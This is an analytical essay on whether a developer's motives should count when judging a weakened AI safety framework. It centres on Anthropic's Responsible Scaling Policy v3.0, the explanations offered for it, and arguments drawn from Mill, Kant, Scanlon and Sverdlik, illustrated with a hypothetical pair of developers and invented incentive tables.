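# Whether the motive behind a weakened AI safety commitment matters for judging it

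## Safety commitments, how they are weakened, and what counts as a motive

A safety framework is a document that states which dangerous capabilities an AI developer tests its models for, and what the developer will do if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the research blog of GovAI, an AI governance institute. A framework consists mainly of commitments, which are statements that the developer will follow some practice. People often disagree about how binding these commitments are.

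Developers revise these documents, and some revisions weaken a commitment by removing it, narrowing it, or leaving more of it to the developer's discretion. Assessors (researchers, watchdogs, regulators, journalists and anyone else who judges a framework in public) then tend to argue at the same time about whether the new text is worse than the old and why the developer changed it. It is easy to treat an answer to the second question as an answer to the first.

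Most of these commitments are voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but Anthropic meets those duties through separate compliance documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) remains, in its own words, a "voluntary framework", which Anthropic can change without the agreement of any customer, regulator or rival. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects part of the board. Anthropic then has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log what changed.

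Anthropic had used this power several times before 2026, and its changelog contains an example of each kind of weakening. In March 2025 it removed a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Two months later it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In October 2024 it had replaced some exact testing rules, such as using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities, with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries. Anthropic gave a reason each time. Some of these revisions also added protections, such as the October 2024 threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

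### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2023 was a set of if-then rules that followed a design by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities. If a model passed a capability threshold, for example by being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and activated ASL-3 in May 2025, chiefly to guard against chemical and biological misuse by people with modest resources.

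The best-known part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deploying models when the required safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's own description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Outsiders took this at face value. The news outlet Semafor described a "binary trigger", and Sarah Myers West, whose remarks appear in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, understood it to mean that Anthropic would stop building tools it could not control. The promise may have been less firm than that. Under version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not yet available, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk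 to acceptable levels" until they were.

Anthropic's policy also had an escape clause, a provision stating in advance when a commitment may be relaxed. Version 1 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would itself help in the defence. Version 2, of October 2024, set a much lower bar. It covered a fairly ordinary competitive situation, in which another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic added that it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

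Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It drops the language about not training or deploying without adequate safeguards, and it no longer specifies safeguards for models two levels beyond the current ones. Protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against state-level thieves now appears only as a recommendation to the whole industry. Williams and Freund also point to some less noticed removals. The new version omits radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. It also drops the duty to write an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, which used to apply once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher.

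Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It kept the ASL-3 protections, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside check on whether the company followed its own procedures.

The main additions are two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic says "are not hard commitments". Anthropic will grade itself against them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use. An outside reviewer has to examine a Risk Report only if Anthropic has redacted it significantly and it covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could produce two years of AI progress in a single year.

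Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that it alone has or will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had none. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

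Four smaller revisions have followed. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 narrowed one requirement. Anthropic now has to give unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received them. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest on Anthropic's list in mid-November, so it is very probably the version in force in December 2026.

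### The reasons Anthropic gave

A stated reason is the justification a developer publishes for a revision. Anthropic published several for version 3.0. The main one, given in the policy itself, is a collective action problem, in which restraint helps if every developer shows it but backfires if only one does. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

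In its announcement of the same day, Anthropic (2026) added some difficulties with the old design:

- The thresholds had proved hard to measure. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial left the matter ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are out.
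- Government action had been slow, in what Anthropic called an "anti-regulatory political climate".
- The safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND judges that its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0, ranked the reasons for the revision differently from the company's announcement. He described it as primarily a correction of design flaws, and said the poor prospects for regulation were not new. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a very costly pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. He wrote that he had felt this pressure, although he did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

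Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### The motives others suggested

A motive is the consideration that actually moved the decision-makers. Several observers suspected that it was something other than what Anthropic had published.

Competition was the most commonly suggested motive. In the CNN report *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco wrote that the company was loosening its principle "in response to competition", though they read Kaplan's remarks as pointing more towards safety. Revenue is a closely related motive. They noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to sell AI tools to businesses, and paraphrased Anthropic as saying that the old policy could hinder its ability to compete in a fast-growing market.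 Anthropic did not discuss its market position in the announcement.

The third suggestion was political pressure. In the same week, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth set Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a Friday deadline for loosening the company's safeguards. If Amodei refused, Anthropic could lose a Pentagon contract worth $200 million, and the government could in effect blacklist it. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* placed the revision "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign". Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* granted that the collective-action argument had a kernel of truth but called it a "spurious justification", and said the timing was impossible to overlook with so much money at stake. Duffy and Eadicicco wrote more cautiously that a connection was not clear.

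Two facts suggest that the Pentagon dispute did not prompt the revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The dispute concerned AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, neither of which is among the policy's risk thresholds, and Karnofsky dates his own push for the revision to February 2025, a year before the ultimatum. But a long period of drafting explains the content of version 3.0 better than it explains why it was released on that particular day, and a company under government pressure might well want to look flexible. The coincidence of dates is weak evidence for any conclusion about motive.

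Anthropic's later conduct is just as hard to interpret. On 30 November 2026, with no general pause commitment in force, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. He called the delays "costly" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This looks like a company that takes safety seriously without a rule requiring it to. But Anthropic had joined the stock market eleven days earlier, and its shares rose on news of the pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so someone who suspects commercial motives everywhere could see one in the pause too.

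### Motive, intention, cause and pretext

Several different things go by the name of "the reason" for version 3.0, and much of the quarrel comes from mixing them up.

A cause is anything that helped bring about the revision, whether or not anyone had it in mind. Fast-moving rivals, inconclusive laboratory trials and the lack of federal legislation are plausible causes. An intention is what the decision-makers set out to do, which was to replace the one-sided duty to pause with reports and public goals. Anthropic announced this intention, so the dispute is mostly over the motive. The same intention is compatible with many motives. Somebody could want to end the duty to pause because they feared that a reckless developer would take the lead, wanted to protect sales or placate the Pentagon, or thought the old rules were distorting the company's risk assessments.

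The terms are easy to confuse when the subject is competition. Competition is very likely a cause of version 3.0. It is also part of the stated reason, because Anthropic argues that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. And critics suspect it is the motive, in the sense that Anthropic wants to win customers. Kaplan's remark that competitors are "blazing ahead" fits the safety argument and the commercial one equally well, so an assessor who quotes it as proof of either motive is assuming what the quote is meant to prove.

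A pretext is a stated reason that did not motivate the decision, though it may still be true. In a purely hypothetical case where Anthropic's leaders cared only about revenue, rivals might still be developing AI without safeguards, and pausing alone might still do no good. The collective-action argument would then be sound even though it was a pretext. Decision-makers can also sincerely act on a reason that turns out to be bad.

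Bad faith here means making a promise without intending to keep it, giving a pretext for changing it, or knowingly letting others rely on a false impression of it. In Anthropic's case, these would have happened at different times, and each would need its own evidence. Showing that the promise was insincere would require evidence of what the company's leaders intended in 2023, when they first adopted the policy, while showing a pretext would require evidence of their thinking shortly before February 2026.

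The false impression arose in the intervening years, and the two sides partly agree about it. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Karnofsky accepts that the impression was easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it. Neither account alleges bad faith, which would require that Anthropic knew people were relying on something untrue and let them. The published escape clause is some evidence against bad faith, since anyone who read the footnotes could find it.

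Under this definition, a developer can break or weaken a promise without acting in bad faith. The amount of harm doesn't show whether the developer acted in bad faith, because weakening a commitment honestly can do great harm and weakening it on a pretext can do none.

Assessors disagree about how much motive should count. On the content-only view, they should judge a revision by its text and expected consequences, whatever the motive behind it. On the credibility view, evidence of bad faith should also lower their confidence in the developer's other commitments. Credibility here means the probability an informed observer should give to a commitment being kept when keeping it means giving something up. If a reliable internal record showed exactly why Anthropic's leaders approved version 3.0, the text of the policy and the ASL-3 safeguards would stay the same. Assessors would still have to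 decide what should change in their judgement.

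## Four things a judgement can be about

What should change depends on what the assessor is judging. Someone who calls a revision bad could mean any of four things:

- The new text is a poor safety policy. This is a claim about what the document requires and what is likely to happen under it.
- The act of revising was wrong. The developer had told people it would do something and then released itself from doing it, perhaps without good grounds or with a misleading explanation.
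- The company has a bad character, in the sense that the people who run it care about the wrong things, or care too little about the right ones.
- The company's other promises are unreliable. This is a forecast, and it can turn out true or false whatever one thinks of the people involved.

The answers can differ. A company can replace a promise it should have kept with a good text, and people who mean well can be very bad at keeping their word. In the argument over version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, people often responded to an objection to one of these things by defending another.

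Two years ago, two hypothetical AI developers, Alder and Birch, sincerely adopted the same pause commitment. Each promised not to release any model that could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon until stricter safeguards were ready. Today both replace that commitment with the same weaker framework, under which a developer tests its models, publishes a risk report, and releases a model if its leaders think the benefits outweigh the risks. Alder's leaders made the change because they had learned from a year of laboratory trials that nobody could tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. Birch's leaders made it because they wanted to ship a model before a share sale. Both companies publicly say they made the change because nobody can measure the threshold. It is true that nobody can, and Birch's scientists face the same difficulty, but Birch is using it as a pretext.

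Suppose also that an assessor knows all of this for certain, and that the leaders within each company agreed with one another. Real assessors can rarely assume either, but fixing the facts makes it easier to see which judgements the motive affects.

### The text

Judged as documents, the Alder and Birch frameworks deserve the same rating. If nobody can measure the threshold, a rule that depends on it is equally useless in both, and if the leaders' discretion is a poor substitute for a rule, that flaw also counts against both.

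When version 3.0 came out, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, predicted that there would be far too little public discussion of whether the new policy was a good one with good consequences (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). Thomas thought the policy was good, but said he could name three significant complaints about it himself and expected to see none of them on X.

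The expected consequences are harder to hold equal. Under the new framework the leaders decide whether to release a model, so the results depend on who they are. Alder's leaders might hold back a model that looked dangerous. Birch's have already decided one safety question on the basis of a share sale and could decide the next the same way. They would have less room to do this if the framework contained only rules that outsiders could check, such as a duty to publish test results before each release. The motive therefore doesn't affect how well the text is drafted, but it can change what an assessor should expect to happen under it, and it matters more when the text allows more discretion. This is one reason it is hard to judge a text separately from the company's reliability. thezvi tried to, covering the broken promises in one post and the new policy in another, but still found that statements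 are much harder to criticise usefully if they aren't commitments.

### The act of revising

Philosophers disagree about whether Birch's motive makes its revision more wrong than Alder's. The early consequentialists, who judged acts by their results, generally thought that motives made no difference to right and wrong, as Sverdlik shows in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*. In the best-known statement of this view, John Stuart Mill held that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing whether he acts from duty or in the hope of a reward, and that someone who betrays a trusting friend does wrong even if he does it to help another friend to whom he owes more.

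On this view, if Alder acted rightly, then so did Birch. Alder gets no credit here for its better motive. If dropping the pause commitment was a betrayal, the leaders' honest worry about measurement would not make it right.

A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected with the case of a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him. Davies argued that nobody would call that rescue morally right. Mill, in a footnote to *Utilitarianism*, replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. The intention is what the agent wills to do, and the motive is the feeling that makes him will it. For Mill, the morality of the act depends entirely on the intention. The tyrant intends a rescue followed by torture, which is a different and far worse act than a rescue. But Mill held that a motive doesn't affect the morality of an act when it "makes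 no difference in the act".

Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, describes a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture, but only for the good publicity. If the tyrant plans nothing further, his intention is unobjectionable and only his motive is bad.

Birch could resemble either tyrant. If its leaders dropped the pause commitment as a first step towards releasing a model they believe to be dangerous, they intended something that Alder's leaders did not, and Mill would judge the act differently. If they mean to release only what Alder would also release, they did the same act from a worse motive. An assessor who follows Mill should therefore ask what the company plans to do under the new text. Evidence about the share sale is relevant to judging the act only so far as it helps to show those plans.

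Unlike Alder, Birch also published a false account of its decision. This was a separate act, intended to deceive people, and Mill's argument does not excuse it.

T. M. Scanlon, who is not a consequentialist, came to a similar view by asking what people want to know when deciding what to do. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he imagines a prime minister whose commander proposes to bomb a munitions factory. The raid would kill some civilians and probably also weaken public support for the war. The commander asks whether this is permissible. It would be absurd to answer that it depends on whether he would intend the deaths or merely foresee them. Similarly, a director of Birch who asks whether the company may drop an unmeasurable threshold needs to hear about the threshold, the alternatives and the people who relied on the old promise, and would not be helped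 by hearing that it depends on why the director wants to drop it.

Scanlon also borrows a case from the philosopher Judith Thomson. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain and also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and looks forward to being rid of him. Her attitude is a serious moral fault, but she may still give the drug, and the patient should not have to wait for a doctor with better intentions. By the same reasoning, Birch should not have to keep a useless rule until it has managers with better intentions.

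The comparison works only because Birch had a good reason available. On Scanlon's account, whether a burden excuses someone from a promise depends partly on whether they could have foreseen it when they promised. A company can usually foresee a share sale. If the sale were the only reason available, Birch would have a weak excuse, and the revision might well be wrong. The failure of measurement is a much better excuse, and it holds for Birch even though nobody there acted on it. On this approach, the assessor should consider all the reasons there were, including those the leaders ignored.

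Scanlon developed the distinction between an act's permissibility and its meaning in his book *Moral Dimensions*, which Lillehammer (2010) examines in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*. Permissibility concerns whether a person may do something. Meaning is the significance, for the person and for others, of the person's willingness to do it for the reason they did. Breaking a promise is normally wrong because one made the promise. If one breaks it for selfish reasons, one can also be criticized for how one decided, and that criticism concerns the act's meaning.

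Scanlon does allow motives to affect permissibility indirectly. In one of his cases, a man pretends to care about a rich relative's health to benefit from the relative's will. This is wrong because people should not mislead others about their reasons or exploit the resulting mistake. Birch also misled people about its reasons. If safety researchers stay at the company, or outsiders stop pressing for the old rule, because they believe the laboratory trials persuaded its leaders, Birch profits from a false belief it created. If its leaders had said openly that they wanted to ship before the share sale, they would not have committed this wrong, although their motive would have been just as commercial.

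Lillehammer objects that some acts are wrong directly because of the reason behind them. His example is someone who tells your friends a true and embarrassing story about you purely to humiliate you. The reason is part of what makes it an act of humiliation, and he sees no need for a deeper explanation of why it is wrong. The objection applies more strongly to Birch's explanation than to its revision. Replacing a threshold is the same kind of act whatever the motive, but an explanation is a pretext only because the leaders' stated reasons differ from their actual ones, so nobody can identify the wrong without mentioning the motive.

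### When a motive changes the consequences

Steven Sverdlik thinks that Mill went slightly too far. He tentatively attributes to Mill one argument for Mill's position, that a motive comes before the act and so cannot be one of its consequences. Sverdlik replies that a motive keeps guiding the act while the person performs it. Someone who kills for money will take the victim's wallet, but someone who kills for revenge may leave it behind. People also care why others treat them as they do, and react accordingly. The motive can change the consequences in both ways, and a consequentialist has to count them.

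Sverdlik illustrates this with two teenagers who are expected to visit their grandmother. One of them enjoys playing cards with her. The other would come only out of duty and cannot hide her boredom. He assigns units of happiness to each outcome:

| | Grandchild | Grandmother | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card player visits | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Card player stays away | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Dutiful grandchild visits | −5 | −5 | −10 |
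| Dutiful grandchild stays away | 10 | −5 | 5 |

A utilitarian would conclude that the card player acts rightly by visiting and the dutiful grandchild acts wrongly, although they do the same thing.

The same could happen with the two developers. Their texts are identical, but Birch's staff might rush the tests to meet the date of the share sale, while Alder's took their time. If the motive became known, Birch's researchers might resign and its rivals might feel free to drop their own commitments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing the useless threshold does 10 units of good at either company, and that the loss of trust does 4 units of harm at Alder and 12 at Birch. Alder's revision then does 6 units of net good, and Birch's does 2 units of net harm.

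This gives motive a real but limited role in judging the act. That role depends on how people carry out the policy and how others respond, which an assessor would have to establish. It also implies, awkwardly, that if Birch kept its secret perfectly and ran its tests exactly as Alder did, the verdict on both would be the same, because the consequences would be the same. In his review of Sverdlik's book *Motive and Rightness*, Pendergraft finds it odd that, on this view, a racist motive can make refusing a handshake wrong only if the motive shows. The result is even stranger for Birch, because better concealment would improve the act, though concealment is one of the main complaints against the company.

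Sverdlik does not claim that such cases are common. He agrees with Mill about the drowning man and expects motives to matter mainly in personal gestures such as visits and favours. Revising a corporate policy is fairly different from a personal gesture, but a safety framework is partly meant to reassure people, so its effects depend partly on what people believe about the company behind it.

### The company's character

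We should judge the characters of the two companies differently, and philosophers mostly agree on this point. Mill thought that motive made a great difference to how we should morally judge the agent. Scanlon would say that the two revisions have different meanings even if both are permissible.

Kant, in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child. His customers get honest service, but he is honest because it is good for business. His conduct therefore conforms to duty without being done from duty, and Kant denies it moral worth. Velleman adds a second shopkeeper, who would like to short-change his customers and refrains only because it is forbidden. On Kant's view, this shopkeeper's act has moral worth.

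The merchant's case applies to Birch only if the companies were entitled to revise their commitments, so an assessor would have to decide that first. Kant is comparing people who all do what duty requires, and he sets aside acts that are contrary to duty, since nobody could do those from duty. If the companies weren't entitled to revise, Alder's better motive would not give its revision moral worth. If they were, Birch, like the merchant, did something acceptable because it was profitable.

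Alder does not automatically pass Kant's test either. Its leaders acted on the failure of the trials, but they might have cared about that failure because they thought it dishonest to keep promising something they could not measure, or because they were tired of paying for the trials. An assessor who finds out which reason moved them learns something about their character, though often less than it seems.

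Scanlon's account of blame suggests how an assessor might respond to a poor verdict on character. In his view, to blame someone is to conclude that their reasons reveal attitudes that damage their relations with others, and to change one's own attitude to match. For example, a friendship might become an arrangement of mutual convenience. Similarly, an assessor who has seen Birch's records might stop trusting its reported test results and start asking for the data. This need not be a punishment, and it does not imply that the revision itself was wrong.

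### The reliability of its other promises

Mill thought a motive mattered especially when it pointed to a settled "bent of character", because such a bent makes further good or harmful acts likely. Birch's leaders have shown that they will give up a safety commitment for a better share price, so they are more likely to do it again.

Some of Birch's promises may still be worth something. Kant's merchant lacks the right motive, but anyone who understands him can predict quite well that he will charge fair prices for as long as they are good for trade. Birch's commitments may likewise be safe where they are easy to keep or where large customers insist on them, but an assessor should worry about the ones that could delay a launch.

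Alder's record raises a different doubt. Its leaders promised to act on a threshold before they knew whether anyone could measure it. Any other commitment of theirs that depends on an untested measurement may fail in the same way, however sincere they are. Birch made the same mistake, so both doubts apply to it. How far confidence in either developer should fall depends on how much more often unreliable developers behave like this than reliable ones do.

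Assessors can also make this forecast without any view about motive. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who could recall only one exception to the rule that AI companies break safety promises as soon as keeping them requires a large sacrifice. As a claim about track records, this would count against Alder as much as Birch. Yudkowsky was speaking from memory, and a careful count would have to include promises that companies kept without anyone noticing. thezvi doubted Anthropic's remaining commitments without concluding that its people were indifferent to safety. He expected them to do what they thought was right at each point, and left readers to decide how far to trust them to choose wisely.

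### The argument over version 3.0

In the exchanges that thezvi collected, the commentator 1a3orn noticed that critics of the revision tended to speak of duties and broken promises, while its defenders spoke of outcomes and the greater good. This looks like an old dispute between moral theories. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that both sides were right. He thought the old policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it, given what the company was trying to do, so abandoning it was correct. But he also thought Anthropic had broken promises and should be held to account, as anyone who breaks promises should. He added that it isn't hard to defend accountability by its consequences, so you don't have to believe in absolute duties to accept it.

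Habryka's reply makes sense once we separate the things being judged. The defenders were mostly talking about whether the old text was worth keeping, while the critics were mostly concerned with how Anthropic had treated the people who believed in that text. thezvi wrote that essentially nobody, even among those who wanted Anthropic to pause, thought it should keep the old commitments purely because it had made them, if that meant pausing when it made no sense.

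It still seems puzzling to hold a company to account for doing the right thing, but Habryka's complaint is easier to understand as one about earlier conduct. In a comment on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. If so, the company owes an explanation for making the promise and for encouraging people to rely on it. Alder would owe one too, because its leaders promised something they could not deliver, even though they revised the promise for a good reason. This complaint does not depend on the motive for the revision, and a critic who tries to strengthen it by alleging greed is making a second argument that needs its own evidence.

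Defenders made a similar mistake in the other direction. When Jared Kaplan said that stopping would not help anyone, he gave a reason for preferring the new policy, but that does not answer somebody who changed jobs or stopped campaigning because of the old one. Some critics concluded from Anthropic's revision that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. They may be right, but one company's decision is weak evidence about the others.

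Drake Thomas kept the questions separate. He considered version 3.0 a substantial improvement. He also said that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement" and deserved criticism. He expected Anthropic to keep following its published policies, provided that nobody read them as promises never to change. These three opinions are consistent with each other, though each could be disputed.

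Another Anthropic employee wrote down in advance some of the things that would make him resign. He listed believing that Anthropic was "net bad for the world" separately from losing trust in the integrity of its leaders. He also listed a serious or wilful violation of the scaling policy, or misleading the public about it. Someone at Birch might find these tests useful. Birch's new framework is as good as Alder's, so the company could still be doing more good than harm while its leaders had plainly failed the test of integrity.

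A critic asked the employee why version 3.0 had not triggered any of his conditions. He answered that updating a policy and violating it were completely different actions. He said a bad update could have triggered either the test of overall harm or the test of integrity, but this one triggered neither. He thought version 3.0 responded to the situation better than earlier versions did. He objected to the old policy because he thought following it would not have led to good outcomes, not because it was costly.

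His answer is strong on overall harm but weaker on integrity, because his own reasons for preferring the new policy do not show what motivated the people who approved it. An honest scientist at Birch could have said the same about the new framework there. Another commenter pressed him on his condition about misleading the public. This commenter guessed that most people had understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would not release dangerous systems, and had not added "unless we publicly change our mind first". Like Williams and Freund, the commenter faulted Anthropic for not correcting that impression. If the commenter is right about what people believed, the complaint would stand even if the new text were excellent and the leaders' motive in 2026 were as good as Alder's.

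## The case for judging only content and consequences

An assessor can believe that motives matter a great deal to a company's character and still leave them out of a published assessment of its framework. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. How dangerous a model is depends on the safeguards around it. The developer's reasons for choosing them make no difference.
2. Motives are hard to verify and easy to allege.
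3. A bad motive does not make the developer's argument for a revision false.
4. If assessors punish motives, companies will make fewer commitments and hide more of their revisions.

Together, these premises are meant to support the content-only view.

### Safeguards and reasons

If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, whether a novice gets that help depends on the filters that screen conversations, the checks on who can use the model, and the security that protects its weights from theft. These safeguards work equally well whether the company installed them out of conscience or to reassure a large customer. An assessor who wants to know how much danger the public is in should therefore look at the safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was fairly reassuring by this measure in the short term, because Anthropic had kept its existing protections.

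But safety frameworks are mostly about safeguards that don't exist yet, and a company's reasons for dropping one safeguard are evidence about whether it will build the next.

A defender of the content-only view can answer that there is better evidence than motive. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or to getting the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. An observer would learn more from knowing how many engineers were working on next year's security than from any theory about what Anthropic's leaders wanted in February. This is a good answer when companies publish such numbers, but when they don't, a well-documented motive may be the best evidence available.

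### Verifying a motive

Companies make these decisions in private, and people accused of a bad motive can hardly prove that they didn't have it. Assessors can easily face the same accusation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI developers manage risk. SaferAI had helped one of the twelve, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, to write its framework, and G42 came third. Suspicious readers can check whether G42's scores were too generous without settling SaferAI's motive, because the researchers disclosed the connection and published the reasoning and quotations behind each of their 780 scores.

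The US Supreme Court had a similar worry about proof in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), when it declined to judge a city's closure of its swimming pools by the council's motives.

A leaked message or sworn testimony sometimes settles why people did something, though. Consequences are also hard to verify, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the pause commitment had been kept, and so whether dropping it made a catastrophe more likely. If difficulty of verification were enough to exclude motives, it would also exclude consequences, which are half of what assessors are supposed to judge under the content-only view.

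Forecasts about consequences are easier to test than claims about motive. Two assessors who disagree about how Anthropic will behave under version 3.0 can agree now on what would prove one of them wrong, such as a missing Risk Report, but they can seldom do this when they disagree about what its leaders cared about. This is a reason to ask for much stronger evidence before making a claim about motive, but not to ignore such evidence if it turns up, for example in a memo from the head of the hypothetical company Birch ordering staff to drop the threshold before the share sale.

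### Arguments and testimony

People commit the genetic fallacy when they conclude that a claim is false because of where it came from. Anthropic's collective-action argument, for instance, depends on how careful its rivals are and how quickly they would catch up, and a list of the company's commercial interests has no bearing on either.

Williams and Freund judged the argument on its merits, largely accepted it, and then used it to criticize Anthropic. They reasoned that if the problem is one of collective action, and existing regulation is too weak to solve it, the company ought to be campaigning hard for stronger rules. They thought its efforts seemed to fall short of that, though they allowed that the political climate made such campaigning difficult. A critic who had dismissed the argument as a cover for greed would have had no reason to work out what it required of the company.

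However, much of what a company says in defence of a revision is testimony rather than argument. When Anthropic reports that a long laboratory trial was inconclusive, outsiders have to take its word for much of that, and its reasons for saying so are relevant to whether they should. Considering those reasons is no more a fallacy than a judge considering a witness's bias.

Someone who judges only content can reply that assessors should be careful with testimony, whoever gives it. Any company that sells models benefits when people believe those models are safe, so an assessor can discount its self-reported results, or ask for the data, without deciding whether its leaders are honest. Williams and Freund do this when they complain that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework". The general rule is sensible, but an assessor who follows it will apply the same discount to every company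 with the same interests, including one that has already lied about its reasons.

### What blame does to promises

Some years ago, after complaints that Anthropic was backpedalling on safety, a member of an online forum suggested that a watchdog should track such cases on something like a "wall of shame". Backpedalling would then have worse consequences for companies, and they might do less of it. Someone who was already tracking companies' policies objected that a wall of shame deters companies from making any commitment specific enough for others to catch them breaking it, and that a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that never makes any.

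People also complain that companies get less criticism when they promise less. Stelling and colleagues name six developers, including Mistral and Zhipu, that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise. None of these companies could make headlines for weakening a framework, because none had published a framework.

An example with invented numbers shows how blame might affect a company's choices. Suppose a company gains 10 units of goodwill by making a commitment, and there is an even chance it will later want to weaken it. If it weakens the commitment openly, it loses 8 units. If it weakens it quietly, it loses 20 units when outsiders notice, which happens half the time. A company that makes no commitment gains and loses nothing.

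On average, promising and then revising openly if necessary is worth 10 − ½ × 8 = 6 units. Promising and then revising quietly is worth 10 − ½ × ½ × 20 = 5. The company therefore does best by making the commitment and being open about any change. Now suppose that assessors add further blame whenever they learn of a weakening, because they suspect a bad motive:

| The company's plan | No extra blame | 6 extra units | 14 extra units |
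|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, and revise openly if necessary | 6 | 3 | −1 |
| Promise, and revise quietly if necessary | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Promise nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company gets the extra blame for every open revision but for only half of the quiet ones, so concealment becomes the better plan. Catching more of the quiet revisions would help in the middle column but not in the last. There, if outsiders caught every quiet revision, revising quietly would be worth −7 and the company would do best to promise nothing.

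The real incentives are more complicated, but companies that explain their decisions give critics more to examine. Anthropic published long explanations of version 3.0, and critics searched them for signs of a pretext. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened their frameworks in 2025 without a clear justification, so their critics had no explanation to search.

The objection is that a promise is worth something partly because breaking it brings blame. Williams and Freund valued the old pause commitment because it raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate safeguards. If nobody blamed companies for going back on their word, they could promise anything. Stelling and colleagues point out that public scoring could encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation, and it may be welcome if fear of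 blame deters those.

The reply is that assessors can still blame companies for their conduct. In the example, they would keep the 8 units for breaking a promise and the 20 for doing so secretly, and drop only the extra blame for a suspected motive. Assessors can establish that a company changed its text without telling anyone, but they usually have to guess at the motive, so the extra blame falls on sincere and insincere companies alike. If they could identify motives accurately, they could blame only the insincere companies, and sincere ones would have nothing to fear. The claim that punishing motives backfires therefore depends on motives being hard to verify.

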